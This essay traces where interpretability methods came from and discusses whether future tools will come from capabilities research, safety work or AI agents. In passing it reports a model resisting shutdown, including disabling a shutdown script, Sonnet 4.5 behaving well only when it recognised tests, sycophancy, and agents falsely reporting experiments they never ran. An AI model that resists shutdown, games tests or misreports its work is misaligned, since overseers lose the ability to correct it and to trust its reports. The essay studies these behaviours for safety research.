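The XOR network from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook is small enough to patch by hand. Its output is y = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2), where h1 and h2 are the two middle neurons. An experimenter runs the network on (1, 1), records h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, then runs it on (0, 1) and copies in one or both of the recorded values.

| Copied from the (1, 1) run | h1 | h2 | Output y |
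|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h1 only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| h2 only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Changing the input from (0, 1) to (1, 1) lowers the output from 1 to 0, a total effect of −1. Copying h2 alone also lowers it by 1, so the indirect effect through h2 is −1. Changing the input while keeping h2 at its old value of 0 raises the output to 2, so the direct effect is +1. The direct and indirect effects add up to 0, not −1, because the final ReLU turns a negative sum into zero. Patching can therefore identify an important component even when the separate effects don't add up to the total.

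A researcher can run a network on the same sentence repeatedly, changing one thing each time, and observe the outcome both with and without the change. This isn't possible in medicine, where nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

Vig and colleagues used patching to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept the word "nurse" and gave the neuron the activation it has for "man".

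To study attention heads, the researchers used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and swapped "she" for "he". In the smallest standard GPT-2 model, which has 144 heads, changing 10 of them had as much effect as changing them all. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised the researchers because the model is far from linear.

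The team wanted a method that linked a model's internals to its behaviour, which probes alone can't do. They were concerned about bias and used it as a case study for a general method. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied a similar technique to language models in the same year.

### Influence functions

Influence functions trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. They estimate how the weights, and therefore the output, would change if the training set contained one more copy of a given example. Statisticians working in robust statistics developed them in the 1970s to study how sensitive an estimate is to individual data points.

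Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into deep learning. If f is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, the influence of a training example z is

−∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the list of trained weights and L is the loss on the example. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how that loss curves around θ. The last gradient shows how the example pushes the weights, and H⁻¹ reduces the push in directions where the training loss curves sharply. The first gradient converts the change in weights into a change in f. Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the estimated effect on f of adding one more copy of the example to the training data.

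Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and its loss on a training number z is ½(z − θ)². Training then sets θ to the average of the training numbers. If there are 1,000 numbers with an average of 3, the Hessian H is 1 and the gradient for a new example of 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. If f is θ itself, the influence is 3, and the predicted change in θ from adding the example is 3/1,000 = 0.003. The actual change is 0.002997.

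Koh and Liang tested the method by deleting examples from a set of handwritten digits and retraining a simple classifier. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. They wanted to explain predictions, debug models and find mistakes in training data. They also showed that an attacker could use the method to make imperceptible changes to training images that cause a network to misclassify other images.

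For a large network, the main obstacle is the size of H. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of H has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided computing H in full by borrowing techniques from research on faster training, but the calculation was still too slow for large language models.

Martens and Grosse (2015) had already faced a similar problem in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*. They wanted to use curvature to take better steps during training, and their method, K-FAC, could train some networks much faster than standard gradient descent. It approximates each layer's curvature matrix by combining two much smaller ones, which for the layer above means storing about two million numbers instead of a trillion. A 2025 tutorial, *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, calls it one of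 the most prominent curvature approximations in deep learning.

Eight years later Roger Grosse, K-FAC's co-inventor, used a refined version to compute influence functions rather than to train models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic, where the earlier record was 300 million. Inverting the small matrices takes substantial computation during training because it has to be repeated, but influence functions need it only once per model. In tests on smaller models, the new estimates were about as accurate as those from the standard method and took far less time.

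One experiment looked for the training passages that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were about unrelated subjects, including church history. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal doesn't want its human crew to leave. Grosse and colleagues concluded that such replies come from imitating similar behaviour in the training data, not from sophisticated planning.

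They also asked whether models mostly repeat a few memorized texts. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of the passages they searched accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the prompt. But no single passage had a large effect on any of the replies they plotted, so the replies seem to draw on many examples. A passage also had almost no influence unless the phrases resembling the prompt came before those resembling the reply.

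The team searched only part of the training data and considered only MLP weights. It also studied models before fine-tuning, whereas the assistant that gave the replies was a larger, fine-tuned model. Influence functions predict the results of retraining poorly in modern networks, so the team checked its estimates against a different quantity, which measures how the trained weights would shift if they had to stay close to their current values.

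Grosse and colleagues state a safety motive. They wanted to know whether a model's request not to be shut down comes from repeating its training data or from drawing on a detailed model of the world. They also mention that a model could pretend to share human values.

### Which tools needed someone who wanted to understand models?

Circuit analysis and activation patching probably would not exist without people who set out to understand models. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of a classifier that was already outdated, which a team judged on benchmark scores would have had little reason to do. The statistics behind activation patching were available to anyone, but copying activations from a sentence about a man into one about a nurse is useful mainly to someone who wants to know which components affect the model's output.

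The logit lens could more easily have come from work outside interpretability, since anyone building a network that can answer before its final layer has to look at predictions from its middle layers. Influence functions already existed in statistics, and engineers have their own reasons to look for bad training data. It is harder to judge whether the version for large language models would have come from other work. It depended on research into faster training, but Grosse's team adapted that research to explain what models had learned.

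Researchers can want to understand models for reasons other than safety. *Zoom In* and the logit lens post treat understanding as worthwhile in itself, Vig's team wanted a better method of analysis, and Koh and Liang wanted explanations and better debugging. Anthropic's work on induction heads and its 2023 work on influence functions are explicitly concerned with advanced AI. Safety researchers therefore did more to extend these tools to large language models than to invent them. The two motives can be hard to separate in one person. Olah co-wrote a 2018 article that expressed hope for "aligned" AI systems, the 2020 essay *Zoom In* that argued for interpretability as a natural science, and the 2022 induction heads paper that presented the same kind of research as a way to make AI safer.

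## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most of the people who developed these interpretability methods had goals other than making AI safer, but only a few were trying to improve performance. The table compares the seven cases with the four purpose-built tools. The years run from the first published result with a recognizable form of the technique to the technique's first use on a language model for safety.

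| Method | Stated motive | Source of the mathematics | Who made it a tool for reading networks | Years until safety use on language models | Main validity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-embedding arithmetic | Find out what a language model's weights had learned | Study of word meaning | Mikolov's group; Turner's group for steering | 10 (2013–2023) | Add the vector to a running model |
| Feature visualization | Understand image networks | Backpropagation, from brain modelling | Erhan's group; later Olah's | No established use | Have people predict activations from the pictures |
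| Sentiment neuron | Classify text better | Statistics | Radford's group; Dalvi's made it systematic | 6 (2017–2023) | Overwrite or remove the unit |
| Probing | See what networks learn about language | Statistics | Academic language researchers | 6 (2016–2022) | Control tasks; remove the property |
| Sparse coding | Explain the visual cortex | Neuroscience | Yun's group; then safety researchers | 26 (1996–2022) | Change a feature; compare with simple probes |
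| Chain of thought | Raise scores | Language modelling | Safety researchers | 2 (2021–2023) | Alter a step or plant a hint |
| Models that describe activations | Interpret and audit models | Language modelling, reinforcement learning | Safety and interpretability researchers | 1 (2024–2025) | Train a model to keep a secret and see if the tool finds it |
| Circuit analysis | Understand how networks compute | Nothing borrowed; reads the weights directly | Olah's group | 2 (2020–2022) | Rebuild or remove the circuit |
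| Logit lens | Curiosity about GPT | The model's own output layer | The blogger nostalgebraist | 3 (2020–2023) | Compare with a trained version |
| Activation patching | Link internals to behaviour | Statistics | Vig's and Geiger's groups | 2 (2020–2022) | Check whether the patched parts account for the whole effect |
| Influence functions | Measure how much one data point affects an estimate | Statistics | Koh and Liang; then Grosse's group | About 50 (1970s–2023) | Retrain without the example |

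Several of these dates are judgement calls. For example, if Vig's study of gender bias counts as safety work, activation patching had no delay.

### How the count depends on the question

The totals below count each method once for each of the three meanings of "origin". The tool is credited to whoever first used the technique to interpret networks.

| Origin | Motive | Mathematics | Made it a tool |
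|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Research on understanding networks | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Statistics or another science | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Dedicated safety work | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Judged by the motive for the original work, at most three of the eleven cases began in capabilities research. That count includes the word vectors, which came from a model built to predict text. Judged by where the mathematics came from, the count would rise to five if two borderline cases were included. Erhan's group generated pictures using backpropagation, which was already standard in capabilities research, and influence functions were extended to large models through a method for faster training.

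If a tool is credited to the people who adapted it to large language models, safety work gets credit for four more tools: steering vectors, sparse autoencoders, circuits and influence functions. Adding these to chain of thought and activation descriptions brings its total to six.

How much capabilities research contributed to interpretability depends most on whether one counts building the networks being studied. People who wanted better results built BERT, GPT-2 and InceptionV1, and without such models there would be little to interpret. If that work counts, capabilities research contributed to all eleven methods. People who agree on every date can therefore still disagree about whether interpretability is a by-product of capabilities research.

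Historians of technology have the same difficulty. In the 1960s the US Defense Department traced the research behind 20 weapon systems and other military equipment. The study looked back about 20 years and classed 91% of the contributing events as technology and only 0.3% as undirected science. The National Science Foundation then commissioned a study of civilian inventions, such as the videotape recorder, that traced contributing events as far back as the 1850s. About 70% of those events were research with no practical mission.

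A researcher's background also affects which field they see the methods as coming from. Lee Sharkey argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that mechanistic interpretability took almost all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of the mind through networks of simple units. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were studying which images excite single brain cells in 1959, and neuroscientists were cooling or burning brain tissue to see what stopped working long before anyone overwrote an activation in a neural network. Sharkey accepts that one could equally call the field a branch of machine learning, and says the neuroscience view comes naturally to him because of how he entered it.

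### Findings, procedures and models

The cases also differ in what they gave to interpretability. The sentiment neuron was mainly a finding, whereas activation maximization and sparse coding were procedures that other people could run on their own networks. Google's contribution to probing was BERT, a model worth studying. Word-embedding arithmetic showed that some offsets carry meaning and provided a formula that others could apply inside a running model. With chain of thought, the model writes an account of its own reasoning, so most of the interpretability work has gone into finding out when that account can be trusted.

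Chain of thought and models that describe activations required scale, because both need a language model that can already write and reason fairly well. Scale also helped with the sentiment neuron. Probing, patching and the logit lens need far less computing power once somebody has released a model. Capabilities research was therefore hardest to replace for methods that needed an expensive model, since few people outside that field had a reason to pay for one.

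Chance played a part in three cases, though the researchers were all already examining a network. Mikolov's group noticed a pattern in its vectors, Radford's group noticed one unusual unit, and Mordvintsev was trying to produce detail in an image when dogs appeared.

People used most of the methods well before anyone had tested them thoroughly. Eleven years passed between Erhan's first pictures and the first measurement of how much people learn from pictures of this kind. Serious critiques of how word analogies and probing were scored came about three years after each method appeared. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that before the critique of probing, many probing methods had seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. An outside test of Activation Oracles came after only a few months, perhaps because more people now do this work and know what went wrong with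 earlier tools.

Newer methods can also have the same problems as older ones. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) discuss systems in which a language model learns to write captions from the activations of a frozen image network, and they point out that the language model is in effect an extremely complex probe. The same is true of a model that describes activations. Hewitt and Liang's concern that a probe may learn the task itself applies more strongly to such a model, because it starts with so much knowledge.

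I see no clear link in the table between a method's origin and how well it has held up, though eleven cases are too few to rule one out. Later work weakened claims about both the sentiment neuron, which came from capabilities research, and feature visualization, which came from curiosity.

### Why so many uses began in 2022 and 2023

Of the ten methods with a date for their first safety use on language models, nine were first used that way in 2022 or 2023, whether the technique was two years old or fifty. The delays therefore mostly reflect how long before 2022 each technique was invented, and are weak evidence of how hard it was to adapt. For sparse coding, for example, the delay was 26 years, and 25 of them passed before anyone tried it on a transformer.

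Recent methods have short delays partly because, by 2022, there were capable language models and a growing group of safety researchers who wanted to study them. The delays also look short because a table can include only methods that have already been used for safety. A technique from 2020 that is first used for safety in 2040 will have a delay of 20 years, but it can't be listed yet.

### Two communities

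Many of those safety researchers did not know that others had been interpreting language models for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace this to the dominance of image research in machine learning. At ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three times as many papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any of the main computational linguistics conferences. Interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's output. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis, which was new to computer vision, from saliency maps.

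When the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, researchers in natural language processing were already using probes, analysing neurons and studying attention. The NLP researchers had held a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and their main conference had added an interpretability track in 2020. The circuits researchers' goals and methods directly continued this work.

The two groups had few chances to meet. Few academics read the newcomers' forums, and some newcomers opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Popular beginners' guides often started the subject's history in 2021 or 2022. In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), safety researcher Stephen Casper says he has often heard colleagues advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature.

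Casper lists several ideas that the safety community had reinvented or renamed. One is the vocabulary for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues described words with several meanings as "polysemous" and their embeddings as being in "superposition" in 2016, four years before *Zoom In* used similar terms for neurons. Others had studied much the same problem under the name "entanglement" since 2012, and neuroscientists knew it as "mixed selectivity". Another example is "contrast-consistent search", a 2022 method by Collin Burns and colleagues that looks for a direction for truth by contrasting statements with their negations. Casper says it was a kind of probing and that the paper did not engage with earlier research on probes.

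Casper also counted circuit analysis as a version of program synthesis, in which software writes a program to fit a specification, but one commenter called that claim far too strong. Another defended reinvention as valuable in itself. This defense has some merit, because when two groups reach the same idea independently, that is some evidence that the idea is sound. But the second group may also repeat the first group's mistakes. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the newcomers repeated old debates, including the one over whether a correlation shows that a model uses a feature.

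Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022) gives the newcomers' view. Nanda thought the field differed in its culture, its research taste, and the kind of evidence its researchers cared about. They more often took one model and one task and tried to understand them completely.

Nanda's main example is a study by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, of how GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The researchers found 26 attention heads that contribute to the answer, "Mary". Some detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to suppress "John", and a third group copies the name that remains. When the researchers disabled a head that copies the name, backup heads partly compensated. Removing a component can therefore make it look less important than it is, which is a problem for any validity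 test that relies on removal. Nanda concedes that the task was cherry-picked because it was easy to interpret, but he hadn't expected even this task to be tractable.

Saphra and Wiegreffe, who write from the academic side, also credit the newcomers with advances. Earlier studies had mostly described attention heads one at a time, while the work on induction heads explained how two heads interact. The newcomers used causal tests more often to check their interpretations of attention, and they brought money, students and public interest to a subject whose researchers had struggled to find an audience.

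The groups have since moved closer together. In 2025, Nanda told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", the academics' standard tool, which he called simple and boring but effective. According to the forum post *What did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023*, "mech interp" now covers any technique for examining a model's internals, and people call the original goal of full reverse engineering "ambitious mech interp".

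### Borrowed tools that disappointed

All eleven methods are well known because they worked well enough for people to keep using or discussing them. Nobody keeps a list of techniques that someone tried on a network and dropped, so a comparison of famous methods will overstate how often borrowing succeeds. Other fields have this problem too. The US National Science Foundation notes that academic case studies cover successful products more often than failed ones.

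Attention maps have been disappointing as explanations of model behavior. Engineers developed attention to improve machine translation, and because the model already computes the attention weights, a map of them looks like a ready-made explanation. Researchers found links between attention and grammar in BERT. But in 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that they could often change a text classifier's attention weights drastically and get nearly the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that the model's own weights can still be meaningful even if other weights also work. The dispute left attention maps as a source of hypotheses that need further testing.

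Saliency maps also fell out of favor, though they came from researchers trying to understand networks. Simonyan's group introduced the term in its 2013 paper on activation maximization. The basic version takes the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. If the score is 3a + 0.1b, pixel a gets 30 times the weight of pixel b. According to Davies and Khakzar, "interpretation" most often meant such methods until general-purpose models became common.

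In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and found that some popular saliency methods still produced much the same picture. Such a picture can't explain what the network learned. The plain gradient passed this test, and researchers have since returned to gradients to shortlist components for causal tests.

If the table included attention and saliency maps, three of its thirteen methods would have been motivated by capabilities research. Attention maps would be the clearest by-product among them, and one of the least reliable methods when used alone.

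Motives are also uncertain, because inventors often describe them years later, when they know which part of the work became famous. For example, Mordvintsev's remark that DeepDream began as an attempt at super-resolution appeared in print four years after the event.

Tools built for interpretability have also had failures that are now forgotten. Bau recounts that in the 1980s, statisticians developed models that people could read directly, such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. These models are still used for small problems, but they did not scale as well as more opaque methods. When researchers tried decision trees for language modelling, the trees did worse than simple models based on short word sequences.

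In 2022, Anthropic tried to make transformers easier to interpret with the softmax linear unit, which makes the neurons in a layer compete so that each is more likely to have one meaning. More neurons did become interpretable, but the design needed an extra rescaling step to perform well. Nanda explains that mixed features seemed to survive because the model kept them too weak to trigger the competition, and the rescaling then amplified them.

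## Will future tools come from capabilities research or from dedicated safety work?

As with the older methods, the answer depends on whether "come from" refers to who had the idea, who built the models and training techniques the tool needs, or who employed the people who made it work. For natural language autoencoders, safety and interpretability researchers had the idea, capabilities research supplied most of the components, and the people who made the method work did so at Anthropic, which earns its money by selling access to language models.

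A funder only needs to know what an extra grant would add. Suppose, using made-up figures, that each year companies spend $50 billion on capabilities research and everyone together spends $100 million on interpretability. Another $10 million would increase capabilities spending by 0.02% or interpretability spending by 10%. Capabilities research could therefore supply most future tools and still be a poor use of a safety grant, because companies will do that research anyway. The main reason not to fund interpretability would be good evidence that capabilities research will soon produce the same tools without the grant.

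### The case for capabilities research

Capabilities research has far more people and computing power than interpretability, so even rare accidental discoveries could add up to many useful tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used AI agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026. With that much work going on, somebody may well find something as useful as the sentiment neuron without looking for it.

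The next interpretability method to come out of capabilities research might come from models that edit weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Two weeks later, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other US universities reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited its own. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, although the model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions. Finding the few weights that matter for mathematics is close to what circuit researchers do, but these experiments measured scores, and an edit can raise a score without anybody learning what the weights do.

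The other main argument for capabilities research is the "bitter lesson", which the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew in 2019 from the history of chess, Go and image recognition. The lesson, as summarized in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm*, is that handmade methods eventually lose to methods that make good use of more computing power. Jacob Steinhardt and the *Activation Oracles* paper both apply it to interpretability by training models to explain other models. If the lesson holds for interpretability, better general training methods will lead to better interpretability tools.

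The evidence so far only partly supports this argument. Sparse autoencoders are a general method that can use a great deal of computing power, but small probes trained on labelled examples beat them at classification. When Bauer's team improved the oracles, the largest part of the gain came from better training questions. Natural language autoencoders sometimes got better at reconstructing activations while their descriptions became less useful.

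Chess programs had a clear objective, winning, and more computing power brought more wins. Interpretability has no equally clear measure of whether a description of an activation is true, so more computing power can improve the wrong thing. The bitter lesson may still hold for interpretability in the long run, but researchers first have to find an objective worth optimizing.

The earlier counts also seem to weaken the argument that capabilities researchers will make most of the tools because they outnumber safety researchers. Capabilities researchers turned only one of the eleven techniques into a way of interpreting networks, though all eleven needed models that other people had built for performance.

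### What performance does not pay for

A company that sells a coding agent has good commercial reasons to find out why the agent writes faulty code. It has much less reason to find out whether the agent behaves well only when it recognizes a test, because that behavior makes the product look better as long as it stays hidden.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. A team that cared only about the score would have stopped there, but interpretability researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%.

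Checking whether a tool gives true answers is also poorly rewarded work. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, writes in his personal essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have thought of. The field therefore uses weaker tests and progresses by meeting slightly stricter ones each time. But a paper that does this can look no more impressive than an older, less rigorous explanation of a similar behaviour, so few people want to write one. Academic curiosity did not lead to prompt checking either. Eleven years passed before anyone measured how much people learn from feature visualizations.

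By-products can also disappear. Chain of thought became less informative in Google's small training run because of a misplaced penalty. It also became less informative in GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI and its critics disagree about why. People who rely on a by-product usually have no say in the design decisions that could remove it.

The case for dedicated safety work also has weak points. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that interpretability had not yet come close to making AI safer. His example was GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuits or activations to find or fix it.

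Potts adds that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 later that year was a small example of such a failure, and interpretability helped with it.

But the tool that helped was a plain steering vector. The Google DeepMind team points out that sparse autoencoders did no better on this problem. Safety researchers had picked an important problem, but they had put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

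In the earlier counts, dedicated safety work also supplied the original motive for only one method and the mathematics for none. This is partly because most of the methods are older than the safety community. Only chain of thought and activation descriptions began after 2020, one in capabilities research and the other in safety work, and two methods are too few to show a trend.

### A division of labour

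One view is that future tools will come from both, with capabilities research supplying models and training techniques, and dedicated researchers deciding what to look for and checking the results. This describes fairly well how steering vectors, sparse autoencoders, activation descriptions and influence functions for large models were developed. It also fits the Sonnet 4.5 audit, in which safety researchers adapted an old technique to a problem that arose as the model improved.

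The mixed view is so flexible that almost any history would fit it. It also leaves out researchers whose aim was neither capabilities nor safety. They started eight of the eleven methods while trying to understand networks, language or the brain, or to solve a problem in statistics. A funder who took the mixed view literally and supported only safety teams would neglect the kind of work that started most of the methods.

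Potts similarly recommends that interpretability researchers diversify away from AI safety, study phenomena that people care about, and do more to improve models. He also thinks the field is opening up research in linguistics and cognitive science. For a safety funder, the risk is that such work won't help safety soon enough to matter. Sparse coding, for example, took 26 years to become useful for safety.

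### Three programmes for the field

Interpretability researchers also disagree about what to build, and each programme implies a different source of tools.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wants researchers to start from a safety goal, choose a proxy task (a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal), and first try the methods that take the least effort. The team learned this partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had measured how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations and how few features they used. The team now thinks it learned little in the first six months about whether the method would give an interpretable account of any activation. It learned much more once it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks.

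One of the team's own investigations shows that simple methods may be enough. A model working on mathematics problems in a computer terminal was warned that asking for the next problem would lead to its shutdown. The terminal also contained the shutdown script, which the model sometimes disabled, even when the prompt asked it not to resist. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought and found that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

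A by-product of capabilities research was enough here, and the safety researchers contributed the question and the test. Under the pragmatic programme, a new or complicated method is justified if standard ones have failed on a well-chosen task and the new one does better. A tool's origin therefore hardly matters, but the programme depends heavily on people who can choose good tasks. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" would do very well on an easy benchmark but miss strategic deception.

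The programme's advice on curiosity-driven research fits the history less well. The team suggests exploring freely for a fixed period, often two weeks, and then looking for a task on which the findings help. It advises against extending the period more than once. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and wants part of the field to do it, but expects researchers to do too much of it because they enjoy it. Olah's group spent thousands of hours on the neurons of one image classifier. A check after two weeks might have ended that project, and feature visualization still has no established safety use on language models.

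Gao's ambitious programme aims to understand networks fully. He compares this to finding a software bug with a debugger instead of printing a few values at a time and guessing. He also argues that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, so knowing why a safety method works gives us a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

To show that the goal is approachable, Gao compares two explanations of simple behaviours. The John-and-Mary circuit from 2022 has well over 1,500 channels, at 64 per attention head, and leaves out the MLPs. His team at OpenAI has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team trained new models to have simple circuits instead of interpreting an existing one. The approach can't scale to the size of the best current models by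 itself, but Gao hopes it could lead to a fully interpretable model on the scale of the first GPT, which would help researchers interpret a larger one.

If this programme succeeds, its tools will come almost entirely from people who set out to understand networks, because nobody competing on performance has a reason to train uncompetitive models. But commercial firms may still contribute to parts of it. For example, one test Gao proposes resembles Goodfire's November 2026 experiment, which replaced neurons' real activations with ones simulated from written descriptions.

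One commenter on the essay argued that full understanding is unattainable because a large model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. That commenter still wanted the research to continue, since its results seem more likely to carry over to very different AI systems. Another commenter worried that pragmatic tools have limited usefulness, because the more developers use a signal to correct a model, the more the model learns to avoid triggering it.

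Steinhardt's end-to-end programme would train AI assistants on tasks that require knowledge of a model's internal structure, such as predicting the effect of changing an activation or finding the neurons that switch a behaviour off. Researchers can check the answers by experiment, so this approach has a clear objective, which activation descriptions lack. Designers could make the assistant's knowledge available to people by forcing that knowledge through a short list of concepts, as in Transluce's concept decoder. They could also reward the assistant when its explanations help a person, or a language model standing in for one, answer questions correctly.

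This programme would use capabilities methods for most of the work, and safety researchers would design the tasks. Its main difficulty is making the results readable, because a short list of concepts loses information, as it did in the concept decoder. An assistant could therefore become very good at predicting a model while people learn only a fraction of the information behind its predictions.

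The programmes are easier to combine than they seem from the debate. Gao's strict tests could serve as training tasks for Steinhardt's assistants, and Nanda's team says it would gladly use a complicated method that beats simple ones on a task that matters.

### Tools that improve the product

Some interpretability research improves models, which gives companies a reason to pay for it. Besides the network that Zeiler and Fergus improved in 2013, Potts cites the discovery of induction heads, which led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. He also cites work on positional encodings, the numbers that represent each token's position in a text. Early versions worked poorly on long texts, and making models larger would not have fixed this. Researchers studied what the models had learned and designed encodings that helped make today's very long inputs possible. From this,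 Potts argues that interpretability need not conflict with the bitter lesson, because it can help people find methods that scale.

Goodfire has built a business on a similar idea. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example. For example, training on text that solves arithmetic problems in pirate slang would improve a model's arithmetic and also make it talk like a pirate. Suppose activations have two numbers, the direction for arithmetic is (1, 0), the direction for pirate talk is (0, 1), and training on this text pushes the activations by (2, 1). The dot products of this push with the two directions are 2 for arithmetic and 1 for pirate talk. An engineer who wants only the arithmetic would prefer a push of (2, 0).

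Deleting the pirate part of the push eventually fails, because the model learns another way to represent pirate talk. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem. In one project, it used a hallucination probe to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. The probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations. According to Goodfire, this reduced hallucinations, and the probe could still detect them in the trained model.

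A firm like this can also measure its success by whether training produces the result its customers wanted. That would give interpretability the kind of steady feedback that has helped capabilities research. But a tool used in training may no longer be a reliable independent check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed reserving interpretability for testing models. As a compromise, Goodfire suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. That helps only if the two sets have different blind spots, and many current tools read the same activations.

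Commercial demand will probably produce good tools for addressing hallucinations, unwanted habits and unreliable code. It is less likely to produce tools for catching a model that behaves well for customers and badly in rare, high-stakes situations, since few customers would notice the difference.

### Research done by AI systems

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, so some future tools may come from them rather than from capabilities or safety researchers. OpenAI reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

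Inventing a method is harder than carrying out a task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI built to measure how well AI models can invent one. Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen it to invent something as good. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best result achieved 15% of the human-invented technique's gain.

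AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar experiment, in which agents had six days to work on the questions from two unpublished papers. The original researchers reviewed the two resulting papers and rejected both. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They also left more than half their budget for model use unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the researchers found many of the same faults in the agents' logs.

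OpenAI's researchers still credit most ideas to people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes what they said about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who worked on safety monitoring and the later stages of training attributed every idea they named to a person. But some who worked on the first stage of training for the newer model said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

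This difference might be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if AI helps most where results are easy to score. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* similarly argues that automated progress in interpretability is likely but may help only with safety problems that have well-specified objectives, because a program can check the results.

Agents can already apply existing interpretability tools. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes competing explanations of a feature and tests them on new prompts. A second agent writes sets of prompts, groups the activations they produce, and searches them for features worth explaining. The system speeds up work that people used to do by hand, but its techniques are familiar.

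Research done by agents also has to be checked. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* presents a system that checks whether automated research follows its plan, gives the same results when repeated, and extends to new cases. Agents sometimes claimed to have removed a component and measured the effect when their code showed they hadn't. The talk concludes that automation won't advance interpretability unless researchers can also automate some of the checking, and that they don't yet have good ways to check the agents that do the checking.

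Faster research will not necessarily favour interpretability. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that AI makes AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. If capabilities and interpretability research both speed up by that much, interpretability researchers will finish more work, but the models they study will also change faster. Tools such as probes, which may need retraining after every update, would then go out of date sooner.

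### Signs to watch
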